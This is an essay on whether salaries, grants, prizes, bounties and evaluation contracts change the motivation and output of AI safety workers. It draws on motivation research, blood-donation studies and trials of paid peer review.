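# Does Paying for AI Safety Work Change Who Does It and What They Produce?

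## How AI safety work is paid for and what crowding out means

AI safety work is research, testing and evaluation meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. Evaluations measure what a system can do and how it tends to behave, often before a company decides whether to release it. People are paid for this work through salaries, grants, prizes and fees. Many of them would do some of it unpaid because they find the problems absorbing or believe that solving them matters a great deal. This raises the question of what payment does besides provide an income.

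Experiments give less support than one might expect to the usual view in economics that a higher reward brings more effort. In a column on the economics site VoxEU, Cala, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues describe their 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of economics experiments on financial incentives and performance. They converted each result to a partial correlation, a scale from −1 to 1 on which 0 means no relation. The typical estimate from a single study lay between 0 and 0.2. But the published record contained fewer negative and statistically insignificant results than it should have, which suggests that researchers tend not to report them. After Cala and colleagues corrected for this, the average effect of money on performance was negligible. It was slightly weaker for school grades and for helping others than for work and games.

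Money can still have an effect when the average is near zero, because the pooled experiments range from blood donation to games, and a reward may spur some people and put off others. The experiments also measure performance at a task, whereas a salary determines whether a person can afford to do the work at all. The result does undermine the assumption that doubling the money for a field will buy twice as much of the same work.

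### Four ways of paying

A salary depends on keeping a job. A manager usually judges the work over months and on many things at once, so one weak paper does little harm, though a run of them can lead to a missed promotion or dismissal. AI companies often add shares, which staff typically receive in instalments over several years and partly forfeit if they leave early. The value of those shares depends on the company's commercial success and has no fixed link to how safe its systems are. A researcher whose finding delays a profitable product could, in principle, reduce the value of her own shares. Nonprofit groups generally cannot offer shares and have to compete on salary. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, describes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) encouraging the groups it supports to budget for higher pay so that they can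 attract the best people.

Unlike most wages, grants are paid before the work is done. A grant pays for a proposed project, and a fellowship pays for a person's time over a fixed period of research or training. Grantmakers judge the proposal and the applicant's record, sometimes very quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders from the public grant proposal platform Manifund, describes small grants from the training organisation BlueDot Impact that take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days to decide. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 through its Alignment Project.

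A grantee who does poor work usually keeps the money already paid but risks losing the next grant, which can be far larger. Manifund (2026), in an appeal for donations to its own grant programme, says that $143,000 in August 2023 got the research group Timaeus started. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Grantees can also lose money for reasons unrelated to their results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation of one researcher over his public statements, and that the donors withheld the money they had not yet paid.

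Prizes and bounties pay for results after they are delivered. A prize rewards the best entry or a finished piece of work, while a bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, in amounts that vary enormously. Economists call both performance-contingent pay because the payment depends on a measured result. The sponsor judges the results, normally by rules it has published in advance, and a participant who finds nothing earns nothing for their time. Some prizes reward work that people did with no promise of payment. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from humans, had paid $75,000 in such retroactive prizes by the end of September 2026. Other prizes are meant to encourage new work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies.

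The last arrangement is the evaluation contract, under which an outside body receives payment, or access, to test an AI system and report on it. Payment depends on carrying out the tests and delivering the report. The client, which may be the company that built the system, judges whether the work was satisfactory. Evaluators can damage their reputations by testing carelessly or missing a danger that later comes to light. But an accurate, unwelcome report may also lose them the next contract and the access they need for testing. Governments buy this kind of expertise too. According to Founders Pledge, which advises donors, the American, British and European Union bodies responsible for testing advanced AI have to subcontract or rely on outside experts to meet even their basic mandates. Contracts and grants can be hard to tell apart. The *AI Safety Fund*, run by an industry association called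 the Frontier Model Forum, makes grants for independent research and third-party evaluations with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists.

### How many people and how much money

The most complete headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, up from 400 three years earlier. About 600 do technical work and 500 work in areas such as policy and advocacy. The estimate comes from listing every organisation known to work on AI safety and using public information to estimate the staff of each. Readers pointed out organisations missing from the list, so the total is more likely too low than too high.

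The size of the undercount depends on who counts as a safety worker. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists more than 500 people as working, "in some sense", on adjusting trained models to improve their answers. Most of them belong to AI companies' ordinary product-training teams, and including them could nearly double the technical total. Under a narrower definition, Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, suggested that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. A second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives Olson's figure as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

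Funding is easier to trace, at least when it comes as grants. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. For philanthropy as a whole, the rows of Manifund's bulletin for 1 November 2026 add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

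Those sums are rough. Manifund takes figures from grant databases where funders publish them, and otherwise estimates from announcements, job advertisements and private communications. Some dollars are counted twice because one funder gives through another. The $250 million entered for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 is a guess, since the foundation had not yet published a list of its AI grants. The $200 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is based on a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The totals also leave out company payrolls, which probably account for a large share of what AI safety workers earn. Even so, grant funding is clearly growing faster than headcount. It looks set to more than triple in one year, while headcount took three years to grow from 400 to 1,100.

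Some of that gap will go on better pay, and some will go on computing rather than human labour. Coefficient Giving urges the groups it funds to plan for larger computing budgets as well as larger salaries. AISI lists computing alongside people and time among the things that the £27 million behind its Alignment Project will pay for. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, a pledge Manifund leaves out of its table. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, points out that some alignment research needs the most advanced models and a great deal of computing, and that independent researchers often struggle to do it. Computing budgets also pay for AI systems that write code and run experiments. Human motivation has no bearing on that part of the spending, but it still matters for the people who decide what the systems should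 work on and whether to believe the results, and perhaps it matters more as each of them directs a larger budget.

### Motives and what a payment can do to them

Psychologists and economists distinguish several reasons for doing a task besides the pay. Intrinsic motivation is interest in the task or enjoyment of it, as when someone spends a weekend working out why a language model makes a strange mistake. Prosocial motivation is the wish to help others or serve a cause. Image motivation is the wish to be seen, by others or by oneself, as the kind of person who does such work. Most AI safety researchers presumably have some of each. Crowding out occurs when payment weakens these motives, and crowding in occurs when it strengthens them, for instance because the worker takes it as a sign that the work matters.

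The idea of crowding out entered public debate with *The Gift Relationship* (1970). In it Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, compared Britain, where donors gave blood without pay, with the United States, where many sold it. He argued that the American system wasted more blood and spread more disease, since people who needed the money had a reason to hide an illness. He also argued that a market in blood discourages donation. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that Titmuss had not explained why the chance to sell blood should stop anyone from donating it, and a comparison of two countries could not settle the question.

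Edward Deci, an American psychologist, tested the question in a laboratory a year later. He asked students to solve puzzles over three sessions and paid half of them a dollar per solution in the second session only. In every session the experimenter left the room for a few minutes, and the students could keep working on the puzzle or do something else. The paid students spent less of this free time on the puzzle after the payments stopped than they had in the first session. With only 24 students, the result was suggestive at best, but the experiment gave later researchers a way to measure interest separately from pay.

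It was largely the Swiss economist Bruno Frey who fitted the idea into economic theory, notably in *Not Just for the Money* (1997). Frey's argument goes into one line of calculus. Let a person's effort e depend on the payment p and on the person's own motivation m, and let m itself depend on p. Then

de/dp = ∂e/∂p + (∂e/∂m)(dm/dp).

The first term is the ordinary effect of a reward and is positive. The second captures the effect of the payment on the person's own motives, and its sign depends on dm/dp. Frey expected dm/dp to be negative when people feel the payment is an attempt to control them, and positive when they take it as recognition. Effort can therefore rise despite crowding out, as long as the first term is larger. The damage may show only after the payment ends and only the weakened motivation remains, which is when Deci measured it.

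The equation describes one person. A team or a field can also change because new people join, which is easy to confuse with a change in the people already there. Suppose ten researchers rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to carry on without pay, and each answers 8. Their employer raises salaries, and a year later the team's average is 6. The same ten people may each now answer 6, in which case the higher pay may have crowded out their own motives. Or the original ten may still answer 8, and the new salary has drawn in ten more people who answer 4, which also gives an average of 6. This second case is a selection effect, a change in who takes up the work.

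In the first case, the employer is paying more and ten of its workers have lost enthusiasm. In the second, its existing workers are as enthusiastic as before and ten more have joined, which is good or bad depending on what people who answer 4 produce. Cutting salaries again would probably drive away some of the newcomers, but it might not restore the enthusiasm of the ten who lost theirs. The employer can't distinguish the two cases by surveying the team twice and comparing averages; it would have to follow the same individuals over time.

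Money might therefore change the motives of people already doing AI safety work, the kind of people who join them, the problems they choose and the quality of what they produce. It might also affect how candid they are, especially if they are paid to evaluate AI companies. Titmuss's paid donor who kept quiet about an illness is an early example of payment discouraging candour. Some funders already take precautions against this. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in the AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees work on.

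## How a payment can weaken or strengthen a person's own motives

Frey's equation doesn't specify whether a payment lowers or raises a person's own motivation, or by how much. A small example shows why the amount matters. One hundred people value doing a task for its own sake at anything from 0 to 100, evenly spread, and each would need to put in time and trouble they value at 60. The 40 people who value the task at more than 60 do it unpaid. A sponsor then offers everyone 10, and the offer lowers the value each person places on the task for its own sake by 20. Now only people who originally valued it at more than 70 take part, because 70 − 20 + 10 = 60. The sponsor has spent 300, and 30 people do the task, ten fewer than before.

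If the sponsor offers 40 and the loss is the same, the bar drops to 40 and 60 people take part. If a payment of 10 instead raises everyone's own value by 5, perhaps because they take it as thanks, the bar drops to 45 and 55 people take part. The sponsor then gets nearly as many people for less than a quarter of the money.

The payment of 40 brings in 20 more people, but it costs the sponsor 2,400 because the original enthusiasts collect the money too. If the sponsor later runs out of funds and the loss of 20 persists, only 20 people carry on, half the number who did the task before the sponsor offered any money.

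The example assumes the loss of 20. Psychologists and economists have offered four possible explanations for such a loss, and they disagree about which payments would cause it.

### Control and competence

Deci and the psychologist Richard Ryan explained the result of Deci's puzzle experiment by people's needs to feel that they act by choice and that they are good at what they do. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) argue that a reward makes people less interested in a task if they experience it as control, and more interested if they take it as proof of skill. Many rewards have some of both effects, so the outcome depends on what someone has to do to get the money.

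Paying people just to turn up should not affect their interest in a task, because they don't have to do the task to earn the money. A surprise reward afterwards should also have no effect, because people could not have felt controlled by it while working. Paying for time spent on the task should reduce interest, because it controls people without giving them any evidence of skill. Paying for finishing the task controls them more, though finishing may be some evidence of ability. Paying for beating a standard is the most controlling, but a person who earns the top amount learns that she is good at the work.

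The 1999 review pooled 128 experiments. Its main measure was the one Deci had used, the free time people spent on the task. Deci and colleagues expressed each effect as d, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The d was −0.40 for rewards given for working on the task, −0.36 for finishing it and −0.28 for performance. A d of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less free time on the task than roughly two out of three unrewarded people.

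People's stated interest changed much less. It fell by 0.15 and 0.17 for the first two kinds of reward, and the review reports no significant fall for performance rewards. Praise raised both the free time people spent on the task (0.33) and their stated interest (0.31).

How a reward was given also mattered. In a 1982 experiment, Ryan told some participants that they had done excellently and "should keep up the good work". He told others only their scores and that these were well above average. The participants who heard the word "should" ended up less interested. A year later, Ryan and two co-authors found much the same when they compared pressuring and neutral ways of giving performance pay.

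On this account, an ordinary research salary should do little harm to motivation. It doesn't depend on any one task, and a researcher with a sensible manager chooses much of what she does. Grants look fairly safe too if the applicant proposed the project herself, and winning one against competition is some evidence of skill. But a grant would be more controlling if the funder released the money monthly as milestones were met. Bounties depend entirely on the result. Participants who keep finding flaws get regular evidence of their skill, but those who find none get only the pressure, and they are the larger group in most contests.

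Retroactive prizes such as the Corrigibility Research Fund's are close to surprise rewards, at least for the first winners, and surprise rewards should not weaken a person's own motives. But anyone who starts a project now in the hope of winning such a prize is working for an expected reward. These are all inferences from studies of students and schoolchildren doing puzzles, and almost nobody has tested them on AI safety workers.

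### Payment as news about the task

A worker might also lose interest because of what he infers from the offer. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, describe a manager who knows something that her worker doesn't, such as how tedious a job is or how likely he is to succeed at it. When she sets a bonus, he wonders why she thought it necessary and revises his estimate of the job or of himself before deciding how hard to work. The bonus therefore affects his effort through both the money and the revised estimate.

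The two economists describe two ways the news can be bad. Sometimes the manager's profit depends on what kind of worker she has. If delegating is profitable only with able staff, she will supervise the less able closely, and a closely supervised worker can infer that she doubts his ability. In other cases the manager doesn't trust the worker to stay motivated. She knows the job is dull and suspects that he has heard this from friends or will notice within weeks. She adds a bonus to stop him giving up, but the bonus partly reveals what she knows about the job.

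Crowding out requires two conditions in this model. The worker must know less than the manager about something that matters to him, and the manager must be more inclined to offer rewards when the task is unattractive or the worker is weak. If the manager instead pays most for the tasks she thinks most promising, the worker takes a high payment as a good sign and becomes more motivated. Bénabou and Tirole expect the knowledge gap to be larger in education or a new occupation than in a standardised job. They also find that an employer can show confidence in a worker by raising the base salary and shrinking the bonus.

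The knowledge gap between those who fund AI safety work and those who do it must vary a great deal. Someone with ten years in alignment research won't learn from a grant offer whether the work is interesting. A physics student considering a switch to the field may learn a lot, and what she learns is probably encouraging, since the large funders say openly that they pay for work they consider urgent. Bounties are harder to interpret, because an AI company that pays outsiders to find flaws may be taking safety seriously or may be outsourcing a chore that its own staff would rather avoid.

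### Image, and the doubt that money creates

Three years later the same economists dropped the knowing manager. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) everyone knows what the task is like, and what observers don't know is why a particular person does it. She chooses how much to do, a, so as to get as much as possible out of

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y).

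Here y is the payment for each unit of work, v_a is how much she values the act itself, and v_y is how much she values money. The first term is what she gets directly from doing the work, and C(a) is the burden of doing it. The last two terms represent her concern for her reputation. E(v_a | a, y) is other people's best estimate of v_a once they have seen how much she did and what it paid, and μ_a is how much she cares about that estimate. E(v_y | a, y) and μ_y are the equivalents for v_y, and their term has a minus sign because few people want to look greedy. Both μ's increase with the visibility of the act. The "other people" can include her own later self, who remembers what she did better than why she did it.

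In the example of the hundred people, a is either 0 or 1, v_a runs from 0 to 100 and C is 60. The loss of 20 would now be a loss of reputation, so a participant could enjoy the task as much as ever and still drop out because doing it no longer reflects well on her.

The loss arises because observers who see someone work unpaid can put it down to v_a, whereas a fondness for money explains paid work equally well. Suppose v_a and v_y follow bell curves and are unrelated across people. Then the weight that observers give to v_a when they see somebody do a lot is

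ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + θ²y²),

where θ is the spread of v_y divided by the spread of v_a. With no payment the weight is 1. With θ at 0.2, a payment of 5 halves it and a payment of 10 cuts it to a fifth.

If cost rises with the square of the work done, C(a) = ka²/2, and nobody minds looking greedy, the average person does

(average v_a + average v_y × y)/k + μ_a·ρ(y).

Bénabou and Tirole plot one of their curves using an average v_a of 4, an average v_y of 1, θ of 0.2 and μ_a of 14.6. With these values and k = 1, people do 18.6 units of work on average when unpaid. The average falls to 16.3 with a payment of 5 and is still only 16.9 with a payment of 10. When the payment exceeds about 12.6, the money outweighs the lost reputation and people do more than they did unpaid.

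When people do mind looking greedy, the smallest payments can do the most damage. In the same setting, the first small payment changes the average by (average v_y)/k − μ_y·θ² for each unit offered. If people differ widely in how much they want money but little in how much they care about the task, θ is large and even a small payment lowers the average sharply.

Bénabou and Tirole measure a payment net of what a person gives up, so a professional's large salary can still count as "small". An engineer who could earn $300,000 elsewhere is visibly making a sacrifice if she takes a nonprofit salary of $100,000. At $300,000 she isn't, so doubts about her motives should start at roughly that salary. Coefficient Giving advises grantees to budget for higher pay, which could slightly reduce the credit some of their staff get for making a sacrifice, but few of them would quit over that if they were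 earning another $200,000 a year.

*Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (Graf, Merz and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that fits the theory well. Participants worked to earn donations for a charity, and some also received money for themselves. The personal payment made them work harder when nobody else could see it. When others could see it, they worked only as hard as unpaid participants, or less hard. The task was the same in both cases, so loss of interest is a poor explanation. If the result carries over to AI safety work, public payouts to named participants are the form of bounty most at risk of weakening motivation. Salaries are less at risk because most employers keep them private.

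### From a favour to a trade

The last explanation is that a payment can change what kind of situation people think they are in. A neighbour may be happy to help move a sofa for nothing but insulted by an offer of two dollars. In *Pay Enough* (1998), Gneezy and Rustichini used two experiments in Israel to test whether people behave this way. A journal published the paper in 2000 as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*.

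The first experiment involved 160 students at the University of Haifa. Each received 60 shekels for coming and had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test. Gneezy and Rustichini split them into four groups of 40. One group earned nothing more for correct answers, and the others earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each. The group with no extra pay averaged 28.4 correct answers. The average was 23.1 with 0.1 shekels (about three US cents) per correct answer, 34.7 with 1 shekel and 34.1 with 3.

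The well-known fall from 28.4 to 23.1 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because a gap that large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. Much of the gap also comes from students who gave up. Eleven students in the 0.1-shekel group got fewer than 16 answers right, against six in the unpaid group. Without these students, the averages are 33.1 unpaid and 30.7 paid, a smaller gap that is also not significant. The tiny payment therefore seems to have led a few students to give up, and there is little sign that it made the rest perform worse.

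For their second experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini used Israel's donation days, when high-school students go door to door in pairs to collect for charity. The researchers gave 90 pairs a talk about the importance of the cause, then offered 30 pairs no payment, 30 pairs 1% of what they collected and 30 pairs 10%. The unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, the 1% pairs 154 and the 10% pairs 219. Nine of the 1% pairs collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. But in this experiment the best collectors also collected less when offered 1%. The top ten unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels and the top ten 1% pairs 316, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

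Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that people behave differently once money is involved than when nobody has mentioned it. Among the paid groups, higher pay never clearly made performance worse, but the group paid a small amount did worse than the unpaid group. Most people don't expect this. The researchers asked 53 other students to act as employers who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer by a test-taker, and 46 of them chose to pay the test-taker a tenth of that as an incentive. Based on the averages above, an employer who paid nothing would have earned 28.4 shekels, and one who paid would have earned 20.8.

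Bénabou and Tirole's two papers mention related cases from outside the laboratory. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in Switzerland who lived where the government was considering a nuclear waste store. Support fell by half when the question included compensation. In another study, Gneezy and Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres began fining them for it. The parents may have come to see the extra time as a service they could pay for, rather than seeing punctuality as an obligation to the staff.

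Both cases could also be explained another way. The offer of compensation could have given Swiss citizens new information about the task, by making them think the waste was more dangerous than they had supposed. Parents could have learned from the modest fine that lateness wasn't very serious. The four explanations are hard to tell apart from behavior alone, because a small payment can backfire under any of them.

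They differ more in what they imply for someone already on a payroll. Work can change from a favour to a trade only once. For a salaried safety researcher, that happened when she signed her contract, so a rise from one comfortable salary to another shouldn't weaken her motives any further by this route. The effect is more likely in volunteers receiving their first payment, particularly if it is a token grant or a small bounty for something they used to do for the cause.

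### What happened with blood donors

Some early evidence supported Titmuss's fear that payment would discourage blood donors. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton, who found that a cash reward brought in new donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

In a 2005 experiment, the Swedish economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed when offered no payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. For men the figures were 28%, 37% and 33%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

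Bénabou and Tirole consider this result a striking match for their image model, assuming that women care more about being seen as caring. The charity option fits the model, since giving the money away removes the doubt about motives. But the 238 participants were split by sex and across three offers, leaving about 40 in each group, so the drop among women amounts to about nine people. They were also agreeing to join a programme, which isn't the same as giving blood.

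Later trials, which counted real donations, mostly don't support the fear that rewards deter donors. In Graf and colleagues' summary, lottery tickets and time off work increased donation, and cinema tickets made no difference. Coupons brought in new donors in the United States, but vouchers had no effect in Argentina. None of these trials found that the reward reduced the number of donors. Survey results had looked worse because people tend to say that incentives don't attract them, regardless of how they act when offered one.

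Most of these rewards weren't cash, and a day off may feel more like thanks than payment. The trials also don't resolve Titmuss's other worry, that donors may hide an illness, because a reward can attract more donors while lowering the quality of the blood.

Graf and colleagues suspected that differences in what people in each country consider acceptable might explain the mixed results, and compared survey answers from 26,192 people in 28 European countries. Where blood services offered time off, people were more likely to have given blood if people in their country generally approved of such rewards. They found no such pattern for money. People in countries that pay donors were less likely to have given blood overall, but this is weak evidence that payment discourages donation, because a country short of donors has more reason to start paying them.

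### Why psychologists and economists disagree

Psychologists and economists have each pooled their own experiments and reached different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. Psychologists mostly measure how much free time people spend on a task after the reward has been removed, whereas economists usually keep the reward in place and measure how much people produce. Under Frey's equation, both conclusions could be true of the same worker.

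The economists themselves found only a weak link between financial incentives and performance. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (2022), the full paper by Cala, Havranek and colleagues behind the VoxEU column, draws on 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals. The average partial correlation between money and performance was 0.046, and most of their corrections for unpublished results reduced it to around 0.02. By one of their methods, significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Only laboratory experiments still showed an effect after the full set of corrections, at 0.07, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.14.

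Psychology may have the opposite bias, because its surprising result is that rewards backfire, and that result is presumably easier to publish. Cala and colleagues point out that none of the psychologists' meta-analyses correct for selective publication. The true effect could therefore be smaller than the −0.40 in Deci's review, although nobody can say by how much without making that correction.

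Part of the disagreement is about which experiments to include. A 1994 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce found that rewards reduced interest only minimally. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong. A reward can't reduce interest that people never had, so a reviewer who mixes dull tasks with interesting ones will find a smaller average loss, as will one who mixes promised rewards with unexpected ones. In their summary of the early psychology experiments, Gneezy and Rustichini report that interest fell significantly only when the reward depended on performance and people knew about it beforehand.

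The economists' data, however, show the opposite of the expected pattern for dull and interesting work. If crowding out happens only on interesting tasks, money should improve performance less on those tasks than on dull ones. Before any correction, Cala and colleagues found an average correlation between money and performance of 0.069 for appealing tasks and 0.025 for unappealing ones. They suggest that researchers and participants may disagree about which tasks are appealing, or that thoughts of the reward may distract people from any kind of task. Either way, the rule that money harms only interesting work is less certain than textbooks suggest.

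Cerasoli and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, pooled 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and sport, covering 212,468 people. People who were more interested in a task tended to perform better, with or without incentives (correlations of 0.21 to 0.45). This link was weaker when pay was tied directly to performance and stronger when it was tied only loosely. Interest better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted its quantity.

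These are correlations, and some of the link between interest and quality may arise because people tend to enjoy what they do well. The split between quantity and quality still matters in a field where one sound result can be worth more than fifty hasty ones. The flaws found through a bounty are easy to count, but a funder who wants a new way to check whether a model is honest is buying quality, and so has more reason to protect the researcher's interest in the problem. Safety work also includes dull tasks, such as labelling thousands of model outputs or rerunning a test after each update. Few people do much of this out of interest, so the main risk of paying for it by the piece is lower accuracy.

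### Effects that reach beyond the paid act

Deci's students lost interest for a few minutes in a laboratory, but what happens over months or years matters more to an employer. Gächter and colleagues looked for lasting effects in eight experiments, reported in *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024; journal publication 2025). In their games, one player acts as an employer and offers a wage, and another acts as a worker and decides how much costly effort to give in return. Workers often give more than they have to when the wage is generous. After a period with explicit incentives, this voluntary cooperation stayed lower even when the incentives had gone, both between strangers and between long-term partners.

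Workers gave less mainly because employers offered lower wages. They still matched their effort to their wage much as before. Much of what looks like a loss of goodwill among staff could therefore begin with the employer. An organisation that introduces bonuses and then lets base salaries fall may blame the bonuses for a drop in effort that any pay cut would have caused.

In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) found a cleaner way to isolate a change in motives. They had 2,058 people in rural Senegal play two donation games with real money, in random order. In only one of the games, donors received a private benefit that grew with their donation up to a threshold. Some people gave more than the threshold even without the benefit. Their last coin earned them nothing extra in either game, so if they gave less when the benefit was offered,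 it must have reduced the satisfaction of giving itself.

They did cut back, by 13% on average. Lancker and colleagues argue that this wasn't simply because people who give an unusually large sum in one game tend to give less in the other. That tendency should appear whichever game came first, but the fall was much larger when the paid game came second. When the paid game came first, giving didn't decline strongly, so the effect seems to have largely gone once the incentive was removed. The effect was also larger among generous donors and among richer and better-educated people, though the team hadn't planned the analysis that identified wealth and education as predictors.

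A similar argument has gone on for years about conservation schemes that pay farmers and other land users to protect forests or water. Crowding out has become a key criticism of these payments, according to *Positive conservation incentives and crowding effects*, a meta-analysis by Lancker and colleagues of experiments with land users. Some of the studies they review found crowding out, others found no effect, and at least one found that payment made people more willing to contribute. One team returned six years after a scheme had ended and found no effect. Other studies found lasting damage, including Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, where parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed.

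Lasting harm is thus possible but far from typical. The day-care parents and the Senegalese donors who first played for free both had an unpaid arrangement before money was involved. Lancker and colleagues conclude that payments are riskier where people already contribute voluntarily than where nobody contributes yet.

### When crowding out is likely

The advice to pay enough or not at all contradicts the advice to pay but not too much. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, suggest that the difference may depend on how motivated people are to begin with. They expect payment to be more likely to crowd out motivation that starts high, and the generous donors in Senegal fit that pattern.

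The arithmetic of participation points in the same direction. If the task in the earlier example cost each of the hundred people 10 instead of 60, 90 would do it unpaid. A payment of 40 that lowered everyone's own value by 20 could bring in only the remaining ten, at a total cost of 4,000, or 400 for each newcomer. If the payment then stopped and the loss of value persisted, only 70 would continue.

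In a bad case for AI safety, a group of enthusiasts spend their evenings trying to make chatbots misbehave and send what they find to the developers. A company then starts to pay them $20 for each accepted report and publishes a list of who earned what. The sum is small, it depends on each result, everyone can see it, and it puts a price on something that people used to do as a service. All four theories give some reason to expect the enthusiasts to lose motivation. At $2,000 a report, the same scheme would probably attract more work than it lost, although Cerasoli and colleagues' results suggest that more reports wouldn't necessarily mean better ones.

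A full-time researcher on a stable salary is paid the same whatever this week's result, has long thought of the work as a job, and would have to do something else for a living without the money. The direct effect of pay, the first term in Frey's equation, is almost certainly much larger for her than any loss of enthusiasm. Most of the roughly 1,100 people who work full-time on AI safety are probably more like her than like the evening enthusiasts.

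That leaves part-time contributors, students on short fellowships and independent researchers with small grants, who receive modest sums and might otherwise carry on unpaid. They are more like volunteer programmers and peer reviewers than like students solving a puzzle. They are most at risk when a funder starts with a token payment and later withdraws it, since they could lose both the money and the feeling that they were doing the work for its own sake.

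## Paying peer reviewers and open-source programmers

AI safety workers have years of specialist training, so blood donors and students solving puzzles are a poor guide to how they respond to pay. Academics who review papers for journals are a closer match, as are programmers who write open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free. Both kinds of work take skill and benefit people who never pay for them. Volunteers did much of this work for decades, and now some people are paid for it while others still do it for free. Outsiders also find it hard to judge. An editor who can't follow a proof may not be able to tell a careful report from a confident one, and few people read the code of the programs they depend on.

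Paying peer reviewers and open-source programmers differs from paying for AI safety work in three ways. A referee usually has a university salary already and spends hours or days on a review, so a $100 fee adds little to her income, whereas a safety researcher may need her salary to do the work at all. Users find many of the bugs in open-source software by running it, but nobody can yet run a more capable AI system, so a mistaken claim about how it will behave can go unnoticed for years. A referee's fee comes from the journal, not from the author whose paper she judges, so trials of paid review can't show how testers behave when the company they are testing pays them.

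### Referees at an economics journal

The best experiment on paid reviewing is still Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor's *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), which randomly divided 1,500 referees of the Journal of Public Economics into four groups. One group had six weeks to send a report and another had four. A third group also had four weeks, and its members got a $100 gift card if they met the deadline. The journal told the last group that it would publish their turnaround times.

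With a six-week deadline, the median referee took 48 days. A four-week deadline alone cut this to 36 days, and adding a gift card cut it by another eight. The shorter deadline cost nothing and saved more time than the gift card did. Publishing referees' review times saved only a few days. The paid reports were about as long as the others, and editors followed their recommendations about as often. The gift card also had little effect on the share of referees who agreed to review or on how quickly they worked for other journals.

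The researchers later stopped the payments and kept tracking the referees, much as Deci had done with his puzzle test, but in a real workplace. The referees who had been earning gift cards were no slower than those who had faced the same deadline without money. Deci's account implies that promising a reward for meeting a standard should have risked reducing their enjoyment of the work. Perhaps they had little enjoyment to lose, because many referees review out of duty. The result would still be useful for AI safety, where checking other people's work is often a duty too.

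Tenured professors responded less than untenured ones to the deadline and the cash, and more to the prospect of having their review times published. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea of image motivation, because someone with a secure job and a good salary has little use for $100 but may still care what colleagues think. Small fees probably have just as little effect on senior researchers at AI companies.

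### Trials of paid review since 2025

Medicine had no comparable experiment until the journal *Critical Care Medicine* ran one between September 2023 and March 2024. Every two weeks, the journal switched between its standard invitation letter and one that offered $250. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports that referees accepted 53% of the 414 paid invitations and 48% of the 301 unpaid ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They completed reviews for 50% of the paid invitations and 42% of the unpaid ones, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The median review took 11 days with the offer and 12 without. Editors gave the reports a median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups, though they scored only 62% of the reports.

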